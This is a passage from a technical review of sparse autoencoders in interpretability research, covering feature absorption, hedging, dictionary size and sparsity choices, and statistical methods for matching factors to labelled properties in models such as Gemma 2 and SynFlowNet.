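To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words and trained a probe for each letter. They compared these probes with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 factors. In one dictionary, a factor for "starts with S" agreed well with the probe but was inactive on *short*, although the model could spell the word. A factor for variants of *short* was active instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the S probe as the main factor's, but its activation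 was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. This no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of the factor's direction that lay along the probe.

The absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but for which the letter's main factors are all inactive and another factor represents the letter. It rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35.

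The trend matters more than the exact figure, which depends on hand-set thresholds and covers a single task. Chanin and colleagues consider the figure an underestimate because it misses cases in which several factors share the absorbed direction or the main factor fires weakly. The metric doesn't work after layer 17 because by then the model has moved the letter's identity to a later token.

At low L0, the letter factors were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Raising L0 made them catch more words but also fire wrongly more often. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied by letter.

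Chemistry has many hierarchies like that of *short* and S. Every phenol contains a benzene ring, and every molecule with chlorine contains a halogen. A general halogen factor could be inactive on most chlorinated molecules even if all the molecules where it is strongest contain a halogen.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption rises with dictionary size, but making the dictionary too small causes another problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how a dictionary with too few factors for all the features mixes parts of the missing features into the factors it has.

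Suppose 30% of inputs contain only the direction a, 10% contain both a and b, and the dictionary has room for one factor. A factor that points exactly along a reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses b in the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards b lowers the average to 0.07, because this adds less error to the first group than it removes from the second. The best single factor for reconstruction therefore represents neither feature exactly.

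Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If b is more common when a is present, the factor for a picks up some of b, although a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this. If b is less common when a is present, the factor for a picks up a negative amount of b, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

In a real model nobody knows the missing features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 factors to a trained dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old factors had contained parts of features that the new factors took over, the old factors' directions should shift along the new factors' directions. After subtracting what random directions would give, the shift shrank as dictionaries grew. It was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 factors or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. L0 had a much smaller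 effect than dictionary size.

Whether a mixed factor is an error depends on what the researchers want to recover. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated features into one direction, in which case a mixed factor describes the network correctly. The researchers know that the features are separate in the toy models, but in Gemma they know only that the factors change when the dictionary grows.

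### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to try to keep the general factors in a large dictionary. The first few factors must reconstruct the embedding on their own, a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors at all these levels.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the first level has only one factor and the mix of inputs is the same as before. If that factor pointed along a and did not fire on *short*, the first level would leave all of a + b unexplained. Its squared length is 2 and it makes up 10% of inputs, so the average error would be 0.2, compared with 0.1 if the factor fired. But the tilted factor gives the lowest possible error at this level, 0.07, so the method replaces absorption with hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that the inner levels hedge as very narrow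 dictionaries do. Giving the levels different weights improved the balance between absorption and hedging, but both problems remained.

Shi and colleagues also caution that nesting imposes a hierarchy during training, so finding general factors in the inner levels and specific ones in the outer levels doesn't show that the model organises its features this way.

### Setting L0 wrongly

A dictionary that is wide enough can also mix features if its L0 is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this in toy models whose features are at right angles. In one model, an average of two out of five features are active at a time, and one feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 found all five. When the researchers started an SAE at the correct directions but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from them, and the factors for the other four features each took on some of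 that feature. When the researchers reversed the correlation, the four factors took on a negative amount of that feature instead.

A larger model had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, whereas a dictionary of the correct directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Minimising the error when the L0 is too low therefore leads training away from the correct directions. This also makes comparisons of sparsity rules at equal L0 less reliable, since a rule that found the correct directions could have a higher error than one that did not. The dictionary also mixed features at an L0 of 18, but many of its factors were still correct, whereas at 5 every factor was affected.

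The starting L0 also mattered. Dictionaries that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 found the correct features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong ones. This favors lowering k during training, as Makhzani and Frey did to prevent dead factors.

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, the study averages the absolute cosine between every pair of factor directions. Factors that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest when mixing is least. In the toy models, the minimum fell at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched the L0 at which small sets of factors best predicted labelled properties. The study concludes that most dictionaries in common use have too low an L0.

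A real network may not have one true L0, since weak features could fade gradually into noise. The result still matters for SynFlowNet, where an L0 of 64 could be too low because pooling combines the features of many atoms. Researchers could check this by measuring the overlap at different values of k.

### Why the objective produces these patterns

Dorrell derives splitting and absorption from the loss function, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Dorrell analyzes an ideal version of the L1 method, in which the encoder does not restrict the coefficients, to find what must be true of two factors in a dictionary if no small change could lower the loss.

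Suppose the directions of two factors have cosine similarity c, and each factor is inactive on some inputs. Dorrell's condition then requires that, among the inputs where one factor is inactive, the other's coefficient is at least 1 − c times its average on at least one input, and at most 1 − c times its average on at least one input. Two independent features at right angles easily meet this condition, since each is sometimes strong and sometimes absent while the other is inactive.

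A pair like "dog" and "labrador" fails because "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is. It therefore can't reach the required level unless c = 1, which would make the two directions identical. So an optimal dictionary can't contain both a complete "dog" factor and a separate "labrador" factor. It can have one factor per breed, which is splitting, or it can keep a "dog" factor that fires only for breeds without their own factor. The second case is absorption, which Dorrell's account treats as splitting with a leftover category.

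A similar condition applies to features missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary has a "dog" factor but none for "labrador", then at the optimum the "dog" factor includes some of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. The same mixing occurs in hedging.

The theory also explains why some factors come in opposite pairs. If the data vary along a single line, a quantity that is above its minimum less than half the time needs one factor, while one that is above it more often generally needs two, pointing in opposite directions from a typical value. Researchers have found such pairs in dictionaries for Gemma 2, and the pairs disappear when the coefficients are allowed to be negative. A yes-or-no property that is nearly always present needs only one factor, but the factor marks its absence, because the offset b already covers the common case. For example, most of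 SynFlowNet's molecules contain an aromatic ring. If the network stored this as an on-off direction, the factor for it would fire on molecules without one.

In a wide enough dictionary, the L1 penalty favors splitting factors until each embedding has its own. For example, two factors along the axes rebuild the embedding (3, 1) with coefficients 3 and 1, for a penalty of 4. A single factor pointing straight at the embedding needs a coefficient of √10, which lowers the penalty to about 3.16. Embeddings that lie in the same direction from the offset can still share a factor, and those very close to the offset need none.

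Dictionaries for language models are far from this limit. But with SynFlowNet's 32,054 molecules, an expansion factor of about 125 would be enough to give each molecule its own factor. The actual dictionary is well below that size, though on any small dataset a wider dictionary may be starting to memorise its inputs rather than finding finer concepts.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and they describe the L1 method, not TopK. Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on the kind of text used to train the SAE and found no violations among about 3,700 sufficiently active factors. On French text, German text and computer code, some pairs of factors violated the conditions. For example, a factor for French loanwords in English text was active on French Wikipedia every time a certain grammatical factor was. A dictionary that suits its training data can therefore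 be a poor fit for other data from the same model.

### No size gives the basic units

Leask and colleagues tested whether there is a correct dictionary size, below which dictionaries miss features and above which they split them. Shi and colleagues describe the results. A dictionary of the correct size would contain a canonical set of units, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic. A unit is atomic if it doesn't break down into smaller ones.

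To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, Leask and colleagues inserted factors from a larger dictionary for the same embeddings, a technique they call stitching. Adding all the factors whose directions resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary lowered its reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information.

They tested whether factors are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own 2,304 factors for each direction. Chanin and colleagues cite a factor for "Einstein" that a meta-SAE broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The factor (a + b)/√2 from the absorption example is the same kind of compound.

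Small dictionaries are thus incomplete, and large ones contain factors that are not atomic. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the meta-SAE left almost half the variance unexplained and decomposed only the directions, without testing how the model uses them. The model might use "Einstein" as a single unit even if its direction is close to a sum of others. Still, the results show that a dictionary can't be treated as the model's list of basic concepts just because it is larger than the last one.

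### What happens in practice

A S and colleagues tried several settings before choosing the SynFlowNet dictionary. With L1 penalties between 0.001 and 0.01 and dictionaries of 1,024 and 2,048 factors, more than 500 factors were active per molecule, about twice the number of dimensions in the embedding. With BatchTopK and k of 8 or 16, between 85% and 97% of the factors were dead. They settled on k = 64 with resampling, which avoided both problems.

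These results show which settings failed, but they don't show that 64 is right. A larger L1 penalty would have made the first group sparser. A S and colleagues appear to have added resampling only after the sweep, so the dead factors at small k may be due as much to the lack of resampling as to the value of k. They chose the final setting for its low error, its sparsity and its few dead factors, but these don't show whether the factors mix features.

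In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) compared expansion factors of 4 and 32, and k of 32 and 100, for MusicGen, a model that generates audio. They kept only factors that were active on 1% to 25% of the music clips they tested. The table gives the number of factors kept for the larger of two MusicGen models, whose embeddings have 2,048 dimensions.

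| Expansion factor | k | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 32 | 32 | 30 | 117 | 149 | 135 | 71 |
| 4 | 100 | 407 | 109 | 147 | 28 | 25 |
| 32 | 100 | 2,344 | 222 | 412 | 131 | 177 |

At layer 12, the same model appears to have either no usable factors or 222, depending on the settings. This is partly because the filter counts a factor as active on a clip if it fires at any moment. A ten-second clip has about 500 moments, so a factor can easily exceed the 25% limit. The largest count of usable factors, 2,344, is less than 4% of that dictionary's 65,536 factors. Some findings were less sensitive to the settings. For example, Singh and colleagues found a factor for distorted rock at layer 36 in three of the four dictionaries.

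Larger dictionaries can also be better for a particular task. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four language models facts about invented authors, then tried to suppress what the models had learned about one author at a time. They damped the factors that were more active on that author than on the others and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Selectivity is the damage on the target author divided by the damage on the authors the model should remember. The table gives its average over all layers.

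| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Selectivity rose considerably with dictionary size in the two largest models and fell slightly in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that wider dictionaries help when they separate the factors for the target author from those for the other authors. The overlap between these two groups fell with dictionary size in the three larger models. But in Llama, the overlap among all live factors had dropped to about a third by 16K and hardly changed after that, while selectivity kept rising, so separation explains at most part of the improvement.

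The design allows other explanations. Hatua and colleagues used the same L1 penalty at every size, which doesn't guarantee the same L0, so sparsity may have changed along with size. They also damped the same numbers of factors in every dictionary, up to 500. That is 12% of the smallest dictionary and less than 1% of the largest, so the intervention may have been more delicate in the larger ones.

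### A procedure

Since no single setting is right for every purpose, researchers can vary the settings deliberately and report what survives.

1. Train a grid of dictionaries. For SynFlowNet this could mean 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 factors, each with k of 16, 32, 64 and 128, and with resampling throughout. A S and colleagues did their work on one modest graphics card, so 16 small dictionaries are affordable.
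2. Record the error, the dead fraction and the average overlap between live directions for each. Set aside any dictionary that is mostly dead or barely sparse.
3. Look for each finding in the other dictionaries, comparing both the directions and the inputs on which the factors fire. One broad factor may correspond to a group of narrow ones, so a search for single matches will miss splits. Some differences come only from the random start, so repeat a few settings with other seeds.
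4. For each labelled factor, examine the inputs that have the property but leave the factor silent. If one other factor is active on most of them, it may have absorbed the property.
5. Report how much of the grid shows the finding and where it fails. Give the number of live factors as a result of the settings, never as the number of concepts in the model. One property may occupy ten factors or an opposite pair, and one factor may mix two properties.

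## Matching factors to labelled properties

A trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. The inputs on which a factor is strongest can suggest a name for it, but this is weak evidence, because a chemist who looks at thirty molecules will usually find something they share. In matching, researchers start with properties they can compute or annotate for every item, then search the dictionary for factors that track them. Each name then comes with a score for how well the factor tracks the property, although a high score can have causes other than a correct name.

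### From labels to a best match

Matching factors to properties starts with labels, which are easy to get for molecules because the software library RDKit computes them from the structure. A S and colleagues used six properties to interpret SynFlowNet's 128-factor autoencoder. Size is molecular weight divided by 500, polarity is a rescaled polar surface area, and flexibility is the number of rotatable bonds divided by ten. Lipophilicity is an estimate of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water. Drug-likeness is the QED score. "Complexity" is a formula that falls as the number of rings rises, so its name can be misleading. Photographs have to be labelled by people. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird pictures that annotators had marked with attributes such as a striped belly.

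Each factor also needs one value per item. A dictionary trained on pooled embeddings provides this directly. If the factor instead has a value for every token, researchers take the average, the maximum or the value at a chosen position, and the factor may match a label under one of these choices but not another.

The researchers then score every factor against every label, choose the best factor for each label on one part of the data, and report that factor's score on another part. If they use the same items for both steps, chance can inflate the reported score, because the factor was chosen for scoring highest on those items. For example, *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) searched a DNA model for factors that mark antibiotic resistance genes. It selected and displayed the factors on the same dataset, so it calls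 the results candidate associations.

Items used to train the SAE are best kept out of both the data for selecting factors and the data for the final test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for selecting factors and 20% for the final test. It also compared each selected factor with a control factor that fired equally often. Firing rate matters because a factor that is almost always active overlaps with nearly every labelled property. When the study ranked factors by firing rate alone, every top-ranked factor had "the" as its strongest token.

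### The scores

For a continuous label such as weight, the usual score is the Pearson correlation. If c is the factor's value and y the label, then

r = average of (c − c̄)(y − ȳ) / (s_c s_y)

where c̄ and ȳ are the means and s_c and s_y the standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Sparse factors rarely do that. A factor that is zero for all light molecules and then rises with weight has a bent relationship to weight, which lowers r even if the factor depends on nothing else.

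For a yes-or-no label, researchers pick a threshold above which the factor counts as active. Precision is the share of active items that have the property, and recall is the share of items with the property on which the factor is active. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 150 of 1,000 molecules contain chlorine and a factor is active on 100 molecules, 90 of which contain chlorine. Precision is 0.9, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.72. Klotz and colleagues set the activation threshold at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) sets it at 0.15 for 8,192 factors of a small DNA model, and finds factors for single nucleotides with high precision but varying recall. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) searches for the best threshold when defining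 what it means for a dictionary to recover a feature. A threshold chosen by search must also be confirmed on fresh data.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random item with the property has a higher factor value than a random item without it, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The chlorine factor, treated as on or off, scores 0.79. A score well below 0.5 means that a high factor value indicates the property is absent.

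Both F1 and AUROC can make a factor look better than it is. F1 can be high for a broad factor when the label is common. About 91% of SynFlowNet's molecules contain an aromatic ring, so a factor that is active on every molecule has an F1 of 0.95 for aromatic rings, even though it doesn't distinguish molecules that have them from molecules that don't. AUROC does not depend on how common the label is, so for a rare label it can be high even when most of the items a factor marks lack the property. If a factor were active on all 92 molecules with boron and on 1% of the other 31,962, its AUROC would be 0.995, but only 22% of the molecules it marks would contain boron. A similar gap appears in real data, where A S and colleagues' supervised probe for thiophene, a sulfur-containing ring found in 3% of the molecules, has an AUROC of 0.975 but an average precision (the mean precision as recall increases)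 of only 0.48.

Correlation suits continuous labels. F1 and AUROC suit common yes-or-no labels, provided F1 is compared with the score of an always-active factor. For rare labels, precision and recall are more informative, as are enrichment tests, which check whether the property is more common among items where the factor is strongest than among items where it is inactive.

### Why exact factors can score low

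The average factor in SynFlowNet's 1,024-factor dictionary is active on about 6% of molecules, and half of the molecules contain a halogen. Suppose one factor is active on 6% of molecules and every one of them is halogenated, so that the factor never makes a false claim. Treated as on or off, the factor has a covariance with the label of

0.06 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03

The standard deviations are √(0.06 × 0.94) = 0.237 for the factor and 0.5 for the label. The correlation is 0.03 / (0.237 × 0.5), or about 0.25. This is the highest correlation with the label that a factor active on 6% of the molecules can have, and the correlation is lower if the factor's strength varies from molecule to molecule.

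This factor also does poorly on other scores. The labelled property is present every time it fires, but its recall is 12%, so its F1 is 0.21, whereas an always-active factor would get 0.67. Its AUROC is 0.56. A researcher who sorts factors by any of these scores would probably discard it.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) matched factors to maps of land cover. They counted a factor as aligned with a class, such as cropland, if its AUROC was at least 0.65 on a sample with equal numbers of pixels inside and outside the class. They folded the score so that a factor also counted if it was less active inside the class than outside. For the AlphaEarth satellite embeddings, 88% of factors aligned with at most one of 20 groups of classes, and most aligned with none, while the typical raw dimension aligned with 12. Many factors may fail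 to align simply because they are active on few pixels, so these counts don't establish that factors have single meanings. An on-off factor with no false positives reaches 0.65 only if it is active on at least 30% of the class, and with 16 of 1,024 factors active at a time, the average factor is active on 1.6% of pixels. Benson and colleagues conclude that the pattern follows from sparsity, because a dictionary of random directions showed it too.

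One remedy is to match a label to a small group of factors, which also helps when splitting has divided a property among several. Klotz and colleagues choose the factor that best matches the label, remove the items it covers, and repeat on what remains until another factor no longer improves F1. An item counts as marked if any factor in the group is active. Groups of up to three factors consistently matched the labels better than single factors did. A halogen label could match a group of separate factors for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine, each of which would score poorly alone. Groups can also fit noise more easily than single factors, so they need a stricter comparison with chance.

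### How high chance can reach

When many factors are compared with a label, the highest correlation will be large even if no factor is related to the label. With n items, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 items. A normally distributed quantity falls more than four standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, about once in 16,000 attempts. In a dictionary of 16,384 factors, the largest correlation should therefore be about 0.4 by chance, so a factor with r = 0.4 on 100 hand-labelled texts is not evidence of a real match.

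Adding items reduces the largest correlation expected by chance much more than removing factors does. The SynFlowNet comparison has 128 factors and six properties, which makes 768 pairs, and a normally distributed quantity goes beyond about 3.2 standard deviations once in 768 attempts on average. Even with only the 3,206 held-out molecules, the standard deviation of a chance correlation would be 0.018 and the largest of the 768 would be about 0.06. The correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 that A S and colleagues report for their strongest factors are too large to come only from searching many pairs.

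The formula is less reliable for sparse factors, because their values are far from normally distributed. Suppose a factor is active on one of 100 items and an unrelated label applies to five of them. There is a 5% chance that the active item has the label, which would give a correlation of 0.44. If all 16,384 factors were like this, about 800 would exceed 0.4 by chance. Related items also cause problems, because 100 molecules made up of ten families of near-copies carry little more information than ten molecules.

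Label shuffling addresses the first problem without a formula. The analyst shuffles the labels among the items, repeats the entire search, and records the highest score. If items have several labels, each item's labels move together to preserve the correlations between labels. After a few hundred repetitions, the recorded maxima show how high the best score gets when no factor is related to the labels. The highest score with the real labels should exceed nearly all of these maxima.

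Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this method on a dictionary of about 32,000 factors for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They compared 1,633 answers to introspective questions that used words such as those for mental or philosophical categories with 1,994 answers to practical questions about subjects like recipes, and looked for factors with a higher average on the introspective answers. To estimate the difference expected by chance, they pooled the answers, split them at random into groups of the original sizes, and took the largest difference over all factors. They did this 200 times, so the smallest p-value they could report was about 0.005.

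After each shuffle of the labels, the researcher has to repeat every choice made in the original analysis, including the choice of the best factor. If only the factor already chosen is rescored, its original score will look far more surprising than it should. Where items come in families, labels should be swapped between whole families. A S and colleagues also shuffled labels, but to check their supervised probes, which then scored at chance (AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52). This shows that the probes can't get a high held-out score from noise, but it doesn't set a chance level for the best of many factors.

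Klotz and colleagues instead estimate the chance level by running the same search on an SAE with random weights, and they subtract the resulting score from that of the trained SAE. The random SAE's score rises with dictionary size because a larger dictionary offers more candidates. Without the subtraction, a comparison of dictionary sizes would favor larger ones even if training had no effect.

### Factor 11 and the trouble with related labels

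A factor can be named after the wrong property even when its correlation with that property is far above chance. The table shows the three factors in the 128-factor autoencoder that correlate most strongly, ignoring sign, with each of SynFlowNet's six properties.

| Property | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Factor 11 (0.76) | Factor 75 (0.57) | Factor 28 (0.53) |
| Polarity | Factor 86 (0.57) | Factor 118 (0.54) | Factor 52 (0.45) |
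| Lipophilicity | Factor 11 (0.41) | Factor 86 (0.39) | Factor 118 (0.36) |
| Complexity | Factor 96 (0.41) | Factor 29 (0.38) | Factor 86 (0.37) |
| Drug-likeness | Factor 28 (0.38) | Factor 62 (0.33) | Factor 11 (0.31) |
| Flexibility | Factor 55 (0.38) | Factor 11 (0.33) | Factor 36 (0.30) |

Factor 11 appears in four of the six rows. It fits lipophilicity better than any other factor does, but the property it fits best is size. If A S and colleagues had not included size among their labels, they would have had reason to call it a lipophilicity factor.

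The properties are related to one another. Adding carbon atoms makes a molecule heavier and usually more lipophilic, and often adds rotatable bonds, while the drug-likeness score (QED) is computed partly from weight. Factor 11 may therefore follow size and correlate with the other three properties only through it. If so, its correlation with lipophilicity should equal its correlation with size (0.76) times the correlation between size and lipophilicity, which would have to be about 0.54 to produce the observed 0.41. Similarly, size would need a correlation of about 0.44 with flexibility and 0.41 with drug-likeness. One can check all three correlations from the molecules alone.

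Partial correlation makes the same comparison in a single number. It measures how a factor f and a property l vary together after removing the part of each that a straight line through size s can predict:

r(f, l given s) = (r_fl − r_fs r_ls) / √((1 − r_fs²)(1 − r_ls²))

Suppose Factor 11 rises with lipophilicity. If size and lipophilicity correlate at 0.54, the factor's partial correlation with lipophilicity, controlling for size, is zero, so size explains the whole association. If they correlate at 0.3, the partial correlation is about 0.30, so the factor contains something about lipophilicity beyond size. If they correlate at 0.8, it is about −0.49, which would mean that among molecules of equal size, the factor is stronger on the less lipophilic ones. The factor's partial correlation with size, controlling for lipophilicity, is about 0.70 when the two properties correlate at 0.54. "Size"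 is therefore a better name than "lipophilicity", but how much better depends on how the labels are related.

Partial correlation removes only the linear effects of properties that someone has thought to compute. Factor 11 might follow the number of atoms, which is closely correlated with weight. Comparing molecules that differ in a single respect could separate the two. For example, replacing a chlorine atom with bromine adds about 44 units of weight but no atoms. If Factor 11 stayed the same across many such pairs, it would be unlikely to represent weight. If it rose, it might be responding to weight or to bromine itself, and other replacements would be needed to tell which. The SynFlowNet checkpoint is lost, so nobody can embed new molecules, and the pairs would have to come from the existing 32,054. A looser test is to check whether the factor still follows lipophilicity among molecules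 within a narrow range of weight.

In their dataset, Guntoro and colleagues paired each stretch of DNA containing a resistance gene with a stretch from the same genome containing a non-resistance gene of similar length and with a similar proportion of the bases G and C. A factor that recognises a bacterial species or long genes therefore does little to distinguish the two stretches in a pair.

Klotz and colleagues created their pairs with an image editor that changed one attribute of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. A classifier checked the edits and people removed the failures. A factor that represents spots should become active when the spots appear, but one that represents a species with spots, or the forest it lives in, should not. For TopK dictionaries, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 factors,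 but the response to the edits peaked in a small dictionary and then fell sharply. For photographs of everyday scenes with one kind of object removed, dictionaries whose single best factors matched the labels better tended to respond less well to the edits. Larger dictionaries evidently contained more factors that matched a label because they represented something that often occurs with the labelled property.

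Accidents in how a dataset was assembled can have the same effect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that a single factor distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82. The factor fires mainly on periods and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space, so the factor scored well on held-out data without detecting style or content. Another factor identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78, although it apparently responds to strings of numbers. Neither a held-out test nor label shuffling would catch such matches, because the association exists in the data.

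Some labels are wrong, which can lower a factor's score. A factor for ungrammatical text scored only 0.76 on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences on which the factor and the labels disagreed looked ungrammatical to Kantamneni and colleagues. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. The majority can also be wrong, but a factor with a modest score may still be more accurate than the labels.

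### The halogen and boron detectors

For the 1,024-factor dictionary, A S and colleagues used enrichment tests. They compared the 30 molecules on which a factor was strongest with 30 on which it was inactive, counting how many in each group contained a given substructure. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the substructure were distributed between the two groups at random. For numerical properties, they used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks.

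This approach suits narrow factors. For the exact but narrow halogen factor from the earlier example, all 30 molecules in the strong group would be halogenated, compared with about 14 of 30 in the silent group. A gap this large would occur by chance about twice in a million attempts, even though the factor's correlation with the label is only 0.25.

A S and colleagues ran 3,959 tests, which matches 37 substructures for each of 107 factors. At p < 0.01, about 40 would pass by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false results among those accepted. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below q × rank / number of tests, and accepts that result and all those before it. At q = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0000025 for the smallest p-value and 0.0007 for the 280th. They also required a gap of more than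 30 percentage points, and 280 tests met both conditions.

The clearest results were separate factors for individual halogens. In one representative run, iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine each had a factor whose strongest molecules all contained that element, compared with 0% to 17% of its silent ones. Boron was present in 90% of another factor's strongest molecules and none of its silent ones. A further factor corresponded to the absence of benzene rings, which were present in none of its strongest molecules and 93% of its silent ones.

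We can't tell from the two percentages how much of a property a factor covers unless we also know how common the property is. About 15% of the molecules, some 4,700, contain chlorine. If a chlorine factor missed nearly all of them, roughly 15% of the silent molecules would contain chlorine too, or four or five out of 30. So a silent group at 17% is no evidence that a chlorine factor has good recall. Fluorine is more informative because 32% of molecules contain it, and a silent group well below that suggests that the factor covers a fair share of them.

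The silent group provides almost no evidence about boron, because 30 molecules chosen at random would have a 92% chance of containing none. The strong group is much more informative, since 27 of its 30 molecules contain boron, a precision of 90%, whereas a random group of 30 would have an average of 0.09 boron compounds. Those 27 are 29% of all the boron compounds in the dataset, so the factor's recall is at least 29%. This is firmer evidence for the claim than the supervised boron probe, whose test set held only about nine positive molecules.

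The benzene result suggests a broad factor. About 60% of the molecules in the dataset contain a benzene ring. For 93% of the silent group to contain one, the factor must be active on most of the molecules without benzene, or roughly a third of the whole dataset. Dorrell's theory predicts this kind of absence factor for a very common property, though benzene is less common than the properties in the theory's clearest cases.

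The results may not extend to the other 917 factors, because these 107 were chosen for having the largest weights in linear probes for the eleven properties. Those properties include halogen and boron, so it isn't surprising that some of the factors detect halogens. A more serious problem is that the 30 strongest molecules may be structurally similar. A factor for one ring framework that happens to carry a chlorine atom would pass the chlorine test, with a p-value far too small because Fisher's test treats the molecules as independent. One could limit the strong group to one molecule per framework and compare it with silent molecules of similar molecular weight. The matches also can't show that the model learned anything in training, because each detector stands for a chemical element that the network receives as input.

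### Factors against supervised probes

A supervised probe measures how much of a property can be read from the embedding, so the best factor can be compared with it. For SynFlowNet, the share of variance explained (R²) in two properties was as follows:

| Property | Best single factor of 128 | Nonlinear predictor on all 128 factors | Linear probe on the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.996 |
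| Drug-likeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

The first column is the squared correlation. Size can be predicted almost exactly from the embedding, but no single factor isolates it, and all the factors together lose a good part of it. A narrow bottleneck explains some of this loss. The 1,024-factor dictionary loses much less, and probes applied to its reconstructions keep a median of 98.3% of their scores. But the probe for flexibility falls from an R² of 0.69 to 0.58, even though the reconstruction omits only 0.15% of the embedding's variance. Flexibility must therefore lie partly in directions with little variance, which contribute little to the reconstruction error.

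Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest comparison on language models. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on the embedding of the last token in Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 factors whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the embedding itself. To avoid selecting methods by their test scores, they chose the best method for each task on validation data and then recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

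Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but this advantage did not hold on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions where a small set of meaningful factors should help: few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. SAE probes still did not improve the average score. One apparent advantage depended on a weak baseline. SAE probes that used each factor's maximum over the whole text beat ordinary probes on the last token in 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text by learning how much weight to give each token.

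SAE probes also did worse when the inputs changed. One factor detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The factor activated more strongly on the English phrase than on its translation into any of 15 languages, and it did not activate on the French translation at all. It should have been labelled "the English words *living room*", but testing only on English text could not have shown this.

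In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar negative results when they tried to detect requests with harmful intent, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. On kinds of disguise absent from the training data, a linear probe on the embedding still had an AUROC above 0.999. A probe on the best single factor did not fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 factors fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but was distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Replacing the embedding with the SAE's reconstruction also lowered a linear probe's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new disguises, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

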